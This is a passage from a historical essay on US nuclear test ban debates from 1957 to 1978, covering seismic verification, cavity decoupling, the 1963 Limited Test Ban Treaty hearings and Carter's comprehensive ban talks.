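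Lawrence changed his position too. He went to Geneva that July as one of the American experts at talks with Soviet scientists on detecting tests, and Bethe was surprised to find him willing to accept a ban. He fell ill there and died in August. Another of the three scientists who met Eisenhower at the White House had died in an accident at the test site, so only Teller among them was still arguing against a ban. Within fourteen months of that meeting, Eisenhower was offering to suspend tests.

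He adjusted it to the new circumstances. State Department (1958) includes a proposal of 30 July from Teller and Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, to limit fallout rather than tests. One version would have allowed each side to release a megaton's worth of fission debris beyond its test sites each year. With devices as clean as Navajo, each side could have set off explosions totalling 20 megatons a year. The other version would have banned all fallout beyond the test site and left everyone free to test underground.

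Eisenhower suspended all testing that October, but the second version outlasted the clean bomb. In a later conversation with Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, he said there was growing evidence that tests were harming people's health, and mentioned strontium-90. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he was coming to think that the United States should give up tests in the atmosphere and leave underground and space tests out of any treaty. He was now ready to remove the danger of fallout by moving tests underground, rather than by testing more, as Teller had proposed. The laboratories could then keep designing weapons but would have little reason to make them clean.

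## Could a ban be verified, and why did expert advisers disagree?

In October 1957, Rabi told Eisenhower that it had been a mistake to accept Teller's advice. The president was hearing from scientists whom Strauss had not chosen, and he soon arranged to do so regularly. That November he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser, and moved Rabi's committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Killian was an administrator by training, but the members included Rabi, Bethe and York, who knew as much about weapons as anyone the Atomic Energy Commission could send. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had led the explosives division at wartime Los Alamos, succeeded Killian in July 1959 and became more sympathetic to a test ban while in the job.

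The committee had its own leanings. Rabi and Bethe had both opposed the hydrogen bomb, most members worked at universities that did not depend on nuclear tests, and Teller had no seat. But Eisenhower could now set one group of insiders against another. Over the next three years, the two groups argued mostly about whether a country could explode a bomb underground undetected.

### The Bethe panel

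In January 1958 the National Security Council asked what each side would lose if testing stopped, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. Bethe chaired the eleven-member panel that studied these questions. Four members came from the weapons laboratories: York and Harold Brown from Livermore, and Carson Mark and Roderick Spence from Los Alamos. Most of the others represented the Defense Department, the Air Force, the Commission and the CIA. On 27 March the panel submitted the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, which all eleven members endorsed and which is printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

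They concluded that a practical system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except some small underground ones. It would need about 70 stations inside the two countries, inspection teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and occasional flights overhead. Except at small yields, the Soviet Union could not then significantly improve its weapons through secret tests without a great risk of exposure.

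The panel could not agree on whether a test halt would be a net military advantage. Its members expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of warhead by the end of 1958, but light warheads for missiles such as Polaris would still need work. If both countries kept testing, they would eventually reach the same physical limits, and the Soviets, who were behind, would improve faster. These forecasts could support either stopping while ahead or finishing the light warheads first. The later *Summary of Print Volume III*, also in Foreign Relations of the United States, credits the group with supporting a suspension, but the panel's members had deliberately left that decision to others.

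Killian's committee, which met at an air base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April, went further and concluded that a halt after the Hardtack tests would preserve an American lead that more testing would erode. Later that month, according to State Department records, Dulles cited the committee's view on an inspected suspension. Laboratory scientists had signed the technical findings on which the committee relied, so its disagreement with the Commission was already about more than physics.

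### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Tests in the air are hard to hide because they release radioactive debris and a pressure wave that instruments can detect thousands of miles away, but an underground test may release neither. The United States learned this from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion that Livermore set off inside a Nevada mesa in September 1957. Brown and Bethe described it in a technical appendix that Lay (1958) circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Most observers two and a half miles away felt no shock, and nobody could find radioactivity from the test without drilling. About 1% of the energy went into seismic waves, the kind of ground vibrations that earthquakes produce. Seismographs a few hundred miles away registered a magnitude of 4.2.

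On the logarithmic magnitude scale, each whole step up means the ground moves ten times as far, after correcting for distance. Each step down brings roughly ten times as many natural earthquakes. Someone monitoring a test ban must therefore detect a signal above the background noise from wind, storms and traffic, and then work out what caused it. The background noise sets the detection threshold.

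Using more seismometers makes explosions easier to detect. An explosion's waves reach neighbouring seismometers together and reinforce one another, while the noise differs at each instrument and partly cancels out. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of instruments, so quadrupling the number doubles the sensitivity.

Telling explosions from earthquakes was harder. The best clue in 1958 was the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards on every side, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushes in some directions and pulls in others. If a station recorded an initial pull, the source was almost certainly an earthquake. But when the signal was weak, noise could hide the first movement.

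In the appendices that Lay circulated, the panel's experts estimated that about 2,500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China were as strong as a 1-kiloton test like Rainier. Analysts with a good network could recognise most of them, but about 300 would remain unexplained. Above 5 kilotons, only about 35 would. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these unexplained events. Seismic signals could locate the source to within about five miles, which left nearly 80 square miles to search. Inspectors might notice roads or unusual activity, but they could prove a violation only by drilling into the debris, which at Rainier lay in a shell of rock 55 feet in radius.

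The Commission gave people a reason to doubt its statements on this subject. In March 1958 it announced that no instrument more than 250 miles away had recorded Rainier. I. F. Stone, an independent journalist, learned from government seismologists that a station in Alaska had recorded it at about 2,300 miles. The Commission corrected the figure within days and called the mistake inadvertent. It may have been, but the original figure understated the range about ninefold, which suited the Commission's opposition to a test ban.

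### Geneva and the moratorium

Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to let scientists from both sides study detection before the politicians negotiated. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with James Fisk of Bell Laboratories leading the Americans. The experts agreed that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to 1 kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

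The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks opened on 31 October. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October. The American round, Hardtack II, undermined the agreement that had made the moratorium possible.

Before Hardtack II, the experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, Rainier. Hardtack II added several more, which were recorded by more stations and at greater distances. Their seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as expected from the Rainier data, or about 0.2 lower on the magnitude scale. The first movement of the ground was also weaker than expected beyond 2,000 kilometres, so analysts could reduce the number of bombs they mistook for earthquakes only by leaving many more earthquakes unidentified.

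The seismologists who reviewed the data for the Air Force concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". Officials discussed the finding at the end of December, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, in Foreign Relations of the United States. Fisk told them that the new data hardly changed the chances of detecting an explosion but made identifying one much harder. That meant more inspections, and the Soviet Union already disliked the idea of allowing any.

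McCone and the Commission wanted to ban only tests that monitors could detect and identify, beginning with those in the atmosphere, and to leave underground tests for later. Teller and Libby had proposed much the same in July, before Hardtack II took place, and its data gave them another reason to support the idea. Dulles, who put the odds of Soviet agreement to adequate controls at less than one in a hundred, would have preferred to keep the data quiet and let the Soviets take the blame when the talks failed. Eisenhower still wanted a comprehensive ban, and American negotiators gave the Soviets the new figures in January 1959.

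Killian accepted the gloomier estimate too, which suggests it was not just the work of people who wanted to keep testing. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, written in the spring of 1959, he called arms limitation urgent but suggested starting with a ban on atmospheric tests. One of his panels had found that better equipment could largely restore the performance promised at Geneva, but it had also warned him about a way to make an explosion much quieter.

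### The big hole

Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who had co-written a *Life* article with Teller opposing a test ban, was studying how a country might hide a test. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and melts its surroundings, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. This is known as decoupling, and officials at the time called it the "Latter Hole" or the "big hole". Latter and his colleagues calculated that it might weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300.

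According to Time's *The Atom*, Teller had been saying for some time that there was no sure way to catch the Soviets cheating with small or underground tests. Latter's theory gave him a far better argument. If the theory was right, a network designed to detect explosions of a few kilotons might miss much larger ones, and a comprehensive ban would restrain only the countries that obeyed it.

The basic idea was already known, and not only to opponents of a test ban. In March 1958 Brown and Bethe had written, in the appendix that Lay circulated, that an explosion in a large chamber might send out a signal ten times weaker. Latter showed that the effect could be far greater than they had supposed. Bethe checked the theory and accepted it. In late 1959 he had to explain it to Soviet scientists in Geneva. He wrote in *The Atlantic* the following August that he had been deeply embarrassed, because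 the presentation implied that the Soviets would cheat on a massive scale.

Bethe disputed that anyone would hide tests this way. A government would have to excavate an enormous space in secret, dispose of the excavated material and trust that nobody involved would talk. It would have to do all this again if it wanted a series of tests. Killian's panels also thought that concealment would be very costly. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, written in the summer of 1959, Killian proposed telling the Soviets everything about the theory and then testing it with them, using real nuclear explosions. He doubted that anything less would convince people either way.

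### How much certainty was enough?

The two camps also disagreed about the purpose of monitoring. Teller asked whether a determined cheat could escape detection. Killian thought that no system would ever be foolproof and that monitoring was mainly meant to make cheating expensive and uncertain.

The American draft treaty of late 1958 provided for inspectors to visit every unexplained event above 5 kilotons and a random 20% of the smaller ones. A country that held one small secret test would have an 80% chance of avoiding a visit. With five tests, its chance of avoiding every visit would fall to about 33%, and with ten, to about 11%. A visit might find nothing, so the chance of being caught was lower than the chance of a visit. But weapons designers usually need a series of tests, and each one would add to the risk.

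How much monitoring a ban needed also depended on what a country could gain by cheating. The Bethe panel thought that a new lightweight hydrogen warhead would probably need a test at about a quarter of its full yield, far above what anyone could easily hide. But small tests could still improve the fission triggers of larger weapons and help develop battlefield weapons. Anyone who considered those gains important had good reason to want tighter monitoring.

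Herbert Scoville, the CIA's representative on the panel, predicted that if the Soviets badly needed to test, they would more likely abandon a moratorium on some pretext than cheat in secret. In September 1961 they did roughly that, openly setting off a series of very large explosions that more or better seismometers would not have prevented.

By then the talks had been failing for some time. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that the technical meetings of late 1959 ended in recriminations, and that in December Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium but would give notice before testing. In early 1960 American negotiators proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which they took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted a threshold, provided that everyone also refrained from smaller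 tests for a time. The *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, records that Eisenhower objected to Khrushchev's version, under which the talks would continue after that period but tests could not resume. The two sides had not yet settled the length of the pause or the number of inspections when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May.

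Burr and Montford trace how the argument over inspections then narrowed to a difference of a few visits a year. American officials began with 20, came to think 8 to 10 were enough, and under President Kennedy considered 6 or even 5. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and a year later again offered two or three. Khrushchev called the inspectors spies, and admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. He therefore had a motive for refusing inspections even if he did not intend to cheat. American advisers could not have known this from seismology.

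### What later tests found

The United States tested Latter's theory without the Soviets. On 3 December 1966, the Sterling experiment exploded a 380-ton device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion of the same size would have been. Since the logarithm of 70 is about 1.85, an explosion that would otherwise register magnitude 4.0 would register only 2.15. Natural earthquakes are roughly 70 times as common at that level.

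Latter was right about the principle, and his estimate was much closer to the truth than Brown and Bethe's guess of a tenfold effect, though the measured effect was less than a quarter of his theoretical maximum. Bethe's practical doubts have also held up fairly well. Sterling was a tiny explosion in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. In 1976 the Soviet Union conducted a larger test, of roughly 8 to 10 kilotons, also in a cavity left by an earlier explosion. It achieved only partial decoupling, and foreign stations recorded it at a magnitude of about 4.

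In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences published *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a study by Holdren, former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew and colleagues. The committee judged that, with a complete monitoring network, nobody could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even with decoupling. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) put that limit below 1 kiloton across Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America for a violator who would accept no more than a 10% chance of detection.

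The network that these committees assessed belongs to the treaty organisation in Vienna. Its plan includes 170 seismic stations, as well as instruments to detect explosions in the air and oceans and to sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. Most of the stations are running. In 2006 the network recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, and a station in Canada later picked up radioactive xenon consistent with it. Inspection is the weak point, because the organisation can send inspectors only after the treaty enters into force, which requires several more countries, including the United States and China, to ratify it.

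### Errors on both sides

Supporters of a ban made optimistic mistakes. The Geneva experts based an estimate for the whole world largely on one explosion, and relied too heavily on the first movement of the ground. Brown and Bethe's warning about cavities did little to qualify the 5-kiloton figure that the public remembered. In February 1958 one of the commissioners complained that Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of a ban, believed that no country could test a weapon without being detected. If Humphrey did believe this, he was wrong, as the Rainier test had already shown.

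The pessimists' corrections also went too far. Burr and Montford note that the estimates based on Hardtack II proved mistaken. One reason is that the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of a seismic signal than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet test sites, so an equal explosion at the Soviet sites would look larger from a distance. In 1962 American researchers also found that the Soviet Union had fewer than half as many earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions as they had assumed. The difference in rock led to another dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Many academic seismologists replied that officials were overestimating the yields, and a joint U.S.-Soviet experiment in 1988 supported their view.

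Both sides tended to err in the direction they favoured. This does not make Latter's physics any less sound. But when many clever people look for ways to hide explosions and few look for ways to detect them, the overall picture of detection will be too bleak, even if every result is correct. The findings of 1962 came after the government began paying scientists to work on detection through Vela Uniform, a research programme it had set up when Killian's panel called for more such work.

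Bethe and Brown behaved rather well in this dispute. Bethe wanted a ban, but he put the cavity problem in writing and later defended the mathematics of a theory that hurt his case. Brown worked for Livermore, but he endorsed a report that called effective monitoring practical. By contrast, Teller explained his doubts in *A ban on testing*, a recorded interview, by saying that knowledge gained through careful testing "should not be eliminated". Someone who holds that view would oppose a ban even with perfect monitoring, so although Teller may have sincerely believed the detection argument, answering it would not have changed his mind.

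### The allegation against China

The argument returned in February 2026, when American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reported that China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create excuses for American tests. Each government had an obvious interest in its version. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test its own weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in July 2026 China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presented China's 30-year moratorium as proof of its restraint.

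The treaty organisation first replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. American officials then said that a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan was an explosion at China's Lop Nur test site. The organisation confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from those data alone.

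Decoupling makes such a signal very hard to interpret. One common formula for explosions in hard rock gives magnitude as 4.45 plus 0.75 times the logarithm of the yield in kilotons. By that formula, a tightly packed explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tons. If the explosion was muffled as well as Sterling was, its magnitude without muffling would have been 4.6, which implies a yield of about 1.6 kilotons. The formula is unreliable for such small events, but the gap between the two estimates is still very large, and the calculation assumes that the event was an explosion. The published evidence neither establishes nor rules out that China tested a weapon. Rombach and Wirth also treat the charge as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*.

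American officials have since raised their suspicions with China in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its methods for detecting decoupled explosions. The tunnel is in the part of the test site where Livermore exploded Rainier.

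## Why did laboratory leaders split over the 1963 treaty?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never solved the problem of secret underground tests in their Geneva negotiations, and in 1963 they agreed to let underground tests continue. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* explains that an underground explosion stayed legal unless it spread radioactive debris outside the country responsible.

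Teller and Libby had proposed something very similar to the treaty in July 1958, but five years later Teller was its best-known opponent. Bradbury supported it, although his laboratory at Los Alamos depended on testing as much as Livermore did. Of the four men who had directed Livermore, York and Brown supported the treaty, while Teller and John Foster, the director at the time, opposed it.

### Why the ban was only partial

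President Kennedy had wanted a comprehensive test ban, largely to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. A comprehensive ban had looked possible in December 1962. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that month that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections.

The talks then stalled over a difference of a few inspections a year. Burr and Montford explain that the original American demand for 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. But in March 1963, according to FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection*, witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union had only a third to a half as many earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions as expected. Sampling a fifth of this smaller number would require only 7 to 10 inspections,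 but Khrushchev would not go above three.

Kennedy was willing to further reduce the number of inspections the United States demanded, but only if the two sides agreed on how the inspections would work, and they never did. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the experts who wanted inspections were "only scientists employed by" governments trying to send in spies. This crude accusation of capture did not fit Bethe, a university professor who wanted a ban and still thought it needed inspectors.

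Kennedy also had to worry about the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". In June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they rejected any comprehensive ban that lacked on-site inspection and did not allow tests too small to detect. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban that excluded underground tests. The Chiefs accepted that such a treaty would not need on-site inspection, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text by 25 July.

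### The August hearings

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard testimony on the treaty in August. FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) lists Teller, Foster and Strauss as the main opposing witnesses. It is a newsletter account by a group that had sent two witnesses to support the treaty. Bradbury, York, Brown, Kistiakowsky and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, supported the treaty. Brown had left Livermore in 1961 to direct research at the Pentagon, a job York had held before him.

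Teller's broadest claim was that the Soviets had probably gained a "decisive lead" from their tests of 1961 and 1962. He said Khrushchev had refused to sign in 1960 but had since learned how to defend his country and now wanted to stop the Americans from learning the same. The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, told the Senate that every other witness thought the United States was ahead. "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller," he added, according to the debate reprinted in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). Fulbright also said that all the other witnesses thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks, but he overlooked Foster and Strauss.

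Teller was partly right about the Soviet position. McNamara conceded that the Soviets led in weapons of tens of megatons, but said the United States was clearly ahead in those below a few megatons and had more bombers and long-range missiles. In a secret paper, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (Office of the Historian), the Joint Chiefs of Staff also judged the Soviets further advanced in missile defence, but thought the United States clearly better able to fight a strategic nuclear war.

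Opponents said the country needed more atmospheric tests to build very large bombs, check whether missile sites could survive an attack, develop a missile defence, and make sure American warheads could get through a Soviet one. McNamara and the scientists who supported the treaty replied that the United States had repeatedly chosen in the 1950s not to build very large bombs, because smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources. McNamara admitted some uncertainty about the missile sites but thought the Soviets knew no more about theirs. Spreading out a large number of missiles would also ensure that enough survived.

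Missile defence took up the most time. The interceptors of 1963 were designed to carry nuclear warheads and explode near incoming missiles. Brown said that the hard parts were spotting the missiles early, telling warheads from decoys, tracking many objects at once and getting an interceptor close enough. He said that most of these problems had "little or nothing to do with further nuclear testing", and that designers could develop the interceptor's warhead with underground tests. York compared the contest between defence and attack to "a race between a tortoise and a hare", in which the attacker was the hare and would win if it stayed awake. McNamara conceded that underground tests could not fully show how well a warhead would withstand blast.

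Brown testified that nobody could explode more than a kiloton in the atmosphere and be reasonably sure of escaping detection. Teller worried more about a sudden, open breach. He imagined the Soviets building a complete missile defence, renouncing the treaty in a day and setting off 100 to 500 explosions in a week to test it. If the results were good, he said, "they will have won the world". Kistiakowsky pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so a delay of a few months before the Americans resumed testing would matter little. That did not quite answer Teller, who was describing a system already built. Brown's evidence answered him better, because a week of explosions would reveal faults in Soviet radars and computers but not fix them.

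The contradictory testimony confused many senators. One undecided senator read it, talked at length with Teller and with Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the treaty, and decided to vote against the treaty. The senator's speech appears in the CIA's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

York and Brown had overseen whole weapon systems at the Pentagon, including the radars and decoys, which may explain why they thought nuclear tests mattered less to missile defence than Teller did. But Brown was also working for an administration that wanted the treaty. Bradbury's position is harder to explain, since he held the same kind of post as Foster. He had been fairly calm about the earlier moratorium. He expected Los Alamos to keep its staff of about 3,300 while it lasted, though he feared losing some of its most imaginative people. In October 1959 he wrote that designers could make some improvements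 to weapons and be confident enough in them to stockpile the weapons without further tests, but he complained that the Defense Department did not share that confidence. The 1963 treaty would disrupt his laboratory far less than the moratorium had.

### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs would have doomed the treaty if they had testified against it. The Chiefs instead endorsed it, four months after insisting on tests in all environments. They said they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions for political reasons. The treaty might divide the Soviet Union from China and discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they thought these benefits would outweigh the technical losses. They worried most that "euphoria" in the West would weaken its military effort.

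They therefore attached four conditions, known as safeguards. Kennedy accepted them, and on 10 September he gave Senate leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that underground testing would continue vigorously and that the laboratories would stay strong. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed hearing on 31 October, shows what the promises would cost.

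| Safeguard | Plans for the financial year 1964 |
|---|---|
| A comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests | Spending rises from $88.0 million to $130.6 million |
| Modern laboratories that attract and keep good scientists | Twelve new building projects, costing $17.9 million over several years |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Spending rises from $6.0 million to $73.2 million |
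| Better detection of foreign tests | The Defense Department takes the main responsibility |

The Commission's total budget for testing more than doubled. The deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, had promised that underground tests would proceed fast enough to "exploit to the fullest" the laboratories' existing capabilities. If that was too slow for the military's requirements, the government would expand the laboratories.

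Livermore, whose director had just testified against the treaty, was to receive $8.8 million, nearly half the building money, for a radiochemistry building, a larger cafeteria and three other projects. Los Alamos was to receive $3.7 million, part of it for an occupational health laboratory that the president's budget office had previously turned down. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman, asked why the health laboratory now had priority. General Austin Betts, who ran the Commission's weapons division, said the government had decided to improve the laboratories "to show the people in the laboratory that weapons work is still important". Hosmer asked whether the aim was partly to give the top scientists "eyeball evidence" of support, and Betts agreed.

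Another Republican, John Anderson, wondered whether the Commission was "just resurrecting things" to take advantage of the treaty. Betts replied that the building was justified on its own merits. Bradbury said the need went back to about 1954, and he described employees at the plutonium plant passing through a decaying wartime hut four times a day. The needs may well have been real, but they were funded because of the treaty. Hosmer thought the government was still spending too little and estimated that the safeguards would require about $1 billion in capital and $250 million a year.

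Several scientists at the August hearings had suggested that the treaty did not by itself call for a large increase in this work. But hardly any senators questioned the safeguards. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 16 to 1, and the full Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September.

The opposing witnesses probably changed few votes. On 29 July, before the hearings began, officials were predicting 80 to 83 votes in favour, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. The safeguards probably did more to preserve the majority. FAS describes many senators as reluctant supporters of the treaty, including Henry Jackson, a longtime ally of the laboratories on the Joint Committee. The Press' *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* (1963) reports that all the service chiefs said their support depended on continued underground testing.

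### Testing after the treaty

Testing continued at a steady rate. Sources that publish counts of American tests differ slightly over what to count as a separate test.

| Year | Tests | Year | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 1963 | 47 |
| 1956 | 18 | 1964 | 45 |
| 1957 | 32 | 1965 | 38 |
| 1958 | 77 | 1966 | 48 |
| 1959 | 0 | 1967 | 42 |
| 1960 | 0 | 1968 | 56 |
| 1961 | 10 | 1969 | 46 |
| 1962 | 96 | 1970 | 39 |

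The United States carried out 251 tests in the eight years to 1962 and 361 in the next eight, an increase of more than 40%. The total for 1962 was exceptional because both superpowers were hurrying to test after the moratorium, and no later year matched it. But the laboratories, which had previously worked in bursts with long gaps between them, now had a regular supply of tests. Betts told Congress that the work had settled into a "steady state".

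### Whose predictions came true

Teller was wrong about a decisive Soviet lead. The Soviets built a missile defence around Moscow, but it had only 64 interceptors, which American missiles could have overwhelmed. They never renounced the treaty to run a quick series of atmospheric tests, and nobody has found evidence that they ran any in secret. The Soviet Union and the United States both sometimes let debris from underground tests drift across a border, which broke the treaty but gave neither a military advantage.

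Later events supported Brown's view of missile defence. In November 1971 the United States tested the warhead for its Spartan interceptor, a Livermore design of nearly five megatons, deep beneath an Alaskan island. The Army brought the system into service in 1975 and shut it down within months. Its radars were vulnerable and an attacker could overwhelm it, and better warheads could not have fixed either problem.

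The opponents were right that the treaty would limit what the United States could learn. Its scientists had only a few high-altitude tests to show how nuclear explosions disrupt radar and electronics, and the treaty barred more. The armed forces could no longer fire a missile with a live warhead to check the whole system, which they had done only once, with a Polaris in May 1962. The country also never matched the largest Soviet bombs. The military hardly missed having bombs that large, and in the 1970s it retired its own biggest, of about 25 megatons.

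Supporters made mistakes too. McNamara predicted that the American lead in ballistic missiles would grow, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles. The treaty did little to cause this, since the Soviets could build missiles without atmospheric tests. The *Statement submitted to the Committee on Foreign Relations of the U.S. Senate* made a better forecast, warning that the treaty would not advance peace if the government followed it with extensive underground testing.

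### Did the laboratories lose?

The Senate approved the treaty over Teller and Foster's objections, and their laboratory, Livermore, lost some of its options. It could no longer test large devices in the open air, and the rule on debris made it much harder to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives. But the laboratories could still test new designs, which mattered most to them. They had more money to do it, and the president had promised the Senate that the work would continue.

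The Chiefs consulted the laboratories before setting the safeguards, but had their own military reasons for wanting tests, so the laboratories did not necessarily plan the outcome. Foster's opposition also counts against a simple theory of material capture. Kennedy said on 20 August that he had already met Foster and Bradbury and that the laboratories would stay "activated and vital", so a director who cared only about his budget had good reason to welcome the treaty. Foster may have believed the technical case against it, or feared that a partial ban would lead to a comprehensive one.

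The partial ban made a comprehensive one harder to achieve, because the public had less reason to demand it once most of the fallout was gone. The safeguards gave the laboratories a presidential commitment to cite whenever a later administration proposed to stop underground tests.

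## How did laboratory directors help stop Carter's comprehensive ban?

Jimmy Carter was the first president to press hard for an end to underground tests since the partial ban thirteen years earlier. As a candidate in May 1976, he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all nuclear explosions for five years and invite other countries to join them. Within a week of taking office in January 1977, he ordered a review of how to stop testing altogether.

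Carter wanted the ban mainly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. India had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, and Carter feared that by 1990 reactors in developing countries would make enough plutonium for 3,000 Hiroshima bombs a year. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a thesis based on the Carter Library's files, shows that he came close to winning India over. In January 1978 the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, told Carter that India would give up all nuclear explosions if the treaty made no exceptions for countries that already had weapons.

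The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to negotiate, and Britain joined the talks in October 1977. The Soviets wanted to exempt their peaceful nuclear explosions, but in November Brezhnev offered to suspend those too. Inspections, which the negotiators of 1963 had failed to agree on, also became less of an obstacle. In January 1978 the Americans stopped demanding a fixed number of compulsory visits. Instead, either side could ask to visit a suspicious site, and the other could refuse. The Americans gave up little by this, because a country that had cheated would turn inspectors away whatever the treaty required. Alan Neidle, a member of the American delegation, later estimated that the three governments had agreed on 90 to 95% of the text by the end of 1977.

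### Opposition inside the government

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed the ban since March 1977. That September, during the talks, they recommended approving a full twelve-month programme of underground tests, according to Department of Defense records. Laboratory directors Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore both submitted statements to U.S. Senate (1977) hearings held between July and September.

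In early 1978 the ban's opponents settled on stockpile reliability, or confidence that stored weapons would work as designed, as their main argument. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the argument most fully. He was a former Livermore director who had testified for the 1963 treaty. In *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*, he wrote that there was no known way to keep reliability high without some nuclear testing. He suggested, among other things, allowing five tests a year of up to 15 kilotons for the first five years of the ban, and much smaller experiments afterwards.

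In March Donald Kerr, a former Los Alamos scientist who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes, testified against the policy of the president he worked for. He told a House committee that a ban would undermine confidence in the stockpile and do little to stop other countries building simple bombs. A year later he succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos.

Some people in power were not persuaded, including the British prime minister, James Callaghan. He had heard that his own experts and Carter's wanted a few explosions under the treaty to check existing weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling Carter he would need "a lot of convincing" that this made sense. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, later asked Carter why the laboratories had not been routinely testing stockpiled weapons if such tests were so important.

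The laboratories' opinion carried weight partly because other officials relied on it. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records a White House meeting on 2 May at which General David Jones gave the Chiefs' two reasons for opposing a ban. The Chiefs doubted that anyone could verify it, and the laboratory directors had said they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without tests. Jones acknowledged that the directors had been talking about a permanent ban, and the committee agreed to ask them about a temporary one.

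On 20 May Carter gave up on a permanent ban and chose a five-year one, as the British had proposed. He refused to allow tests in the kiloton range while it lasted. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, reports that the directors, the Chiefs and the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, complained of being left out of the decision. But on 2 May the Energy Department, represented by Kerr, had said it could accept five years if the government planned to resume testing afterwards. On 12 June Schlesinger argued that, if Carter would not permit kiloton tests, the choice between three years and five would decide whether the laboratories kept their capabilities. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* also records his estimate that the treaty would take another 18 to 24 months to come into force.

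### Two hours with the president

Schlesinger, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and run the Defense Department, arranged for Agnew and Batzel to see Carter in June 1978.

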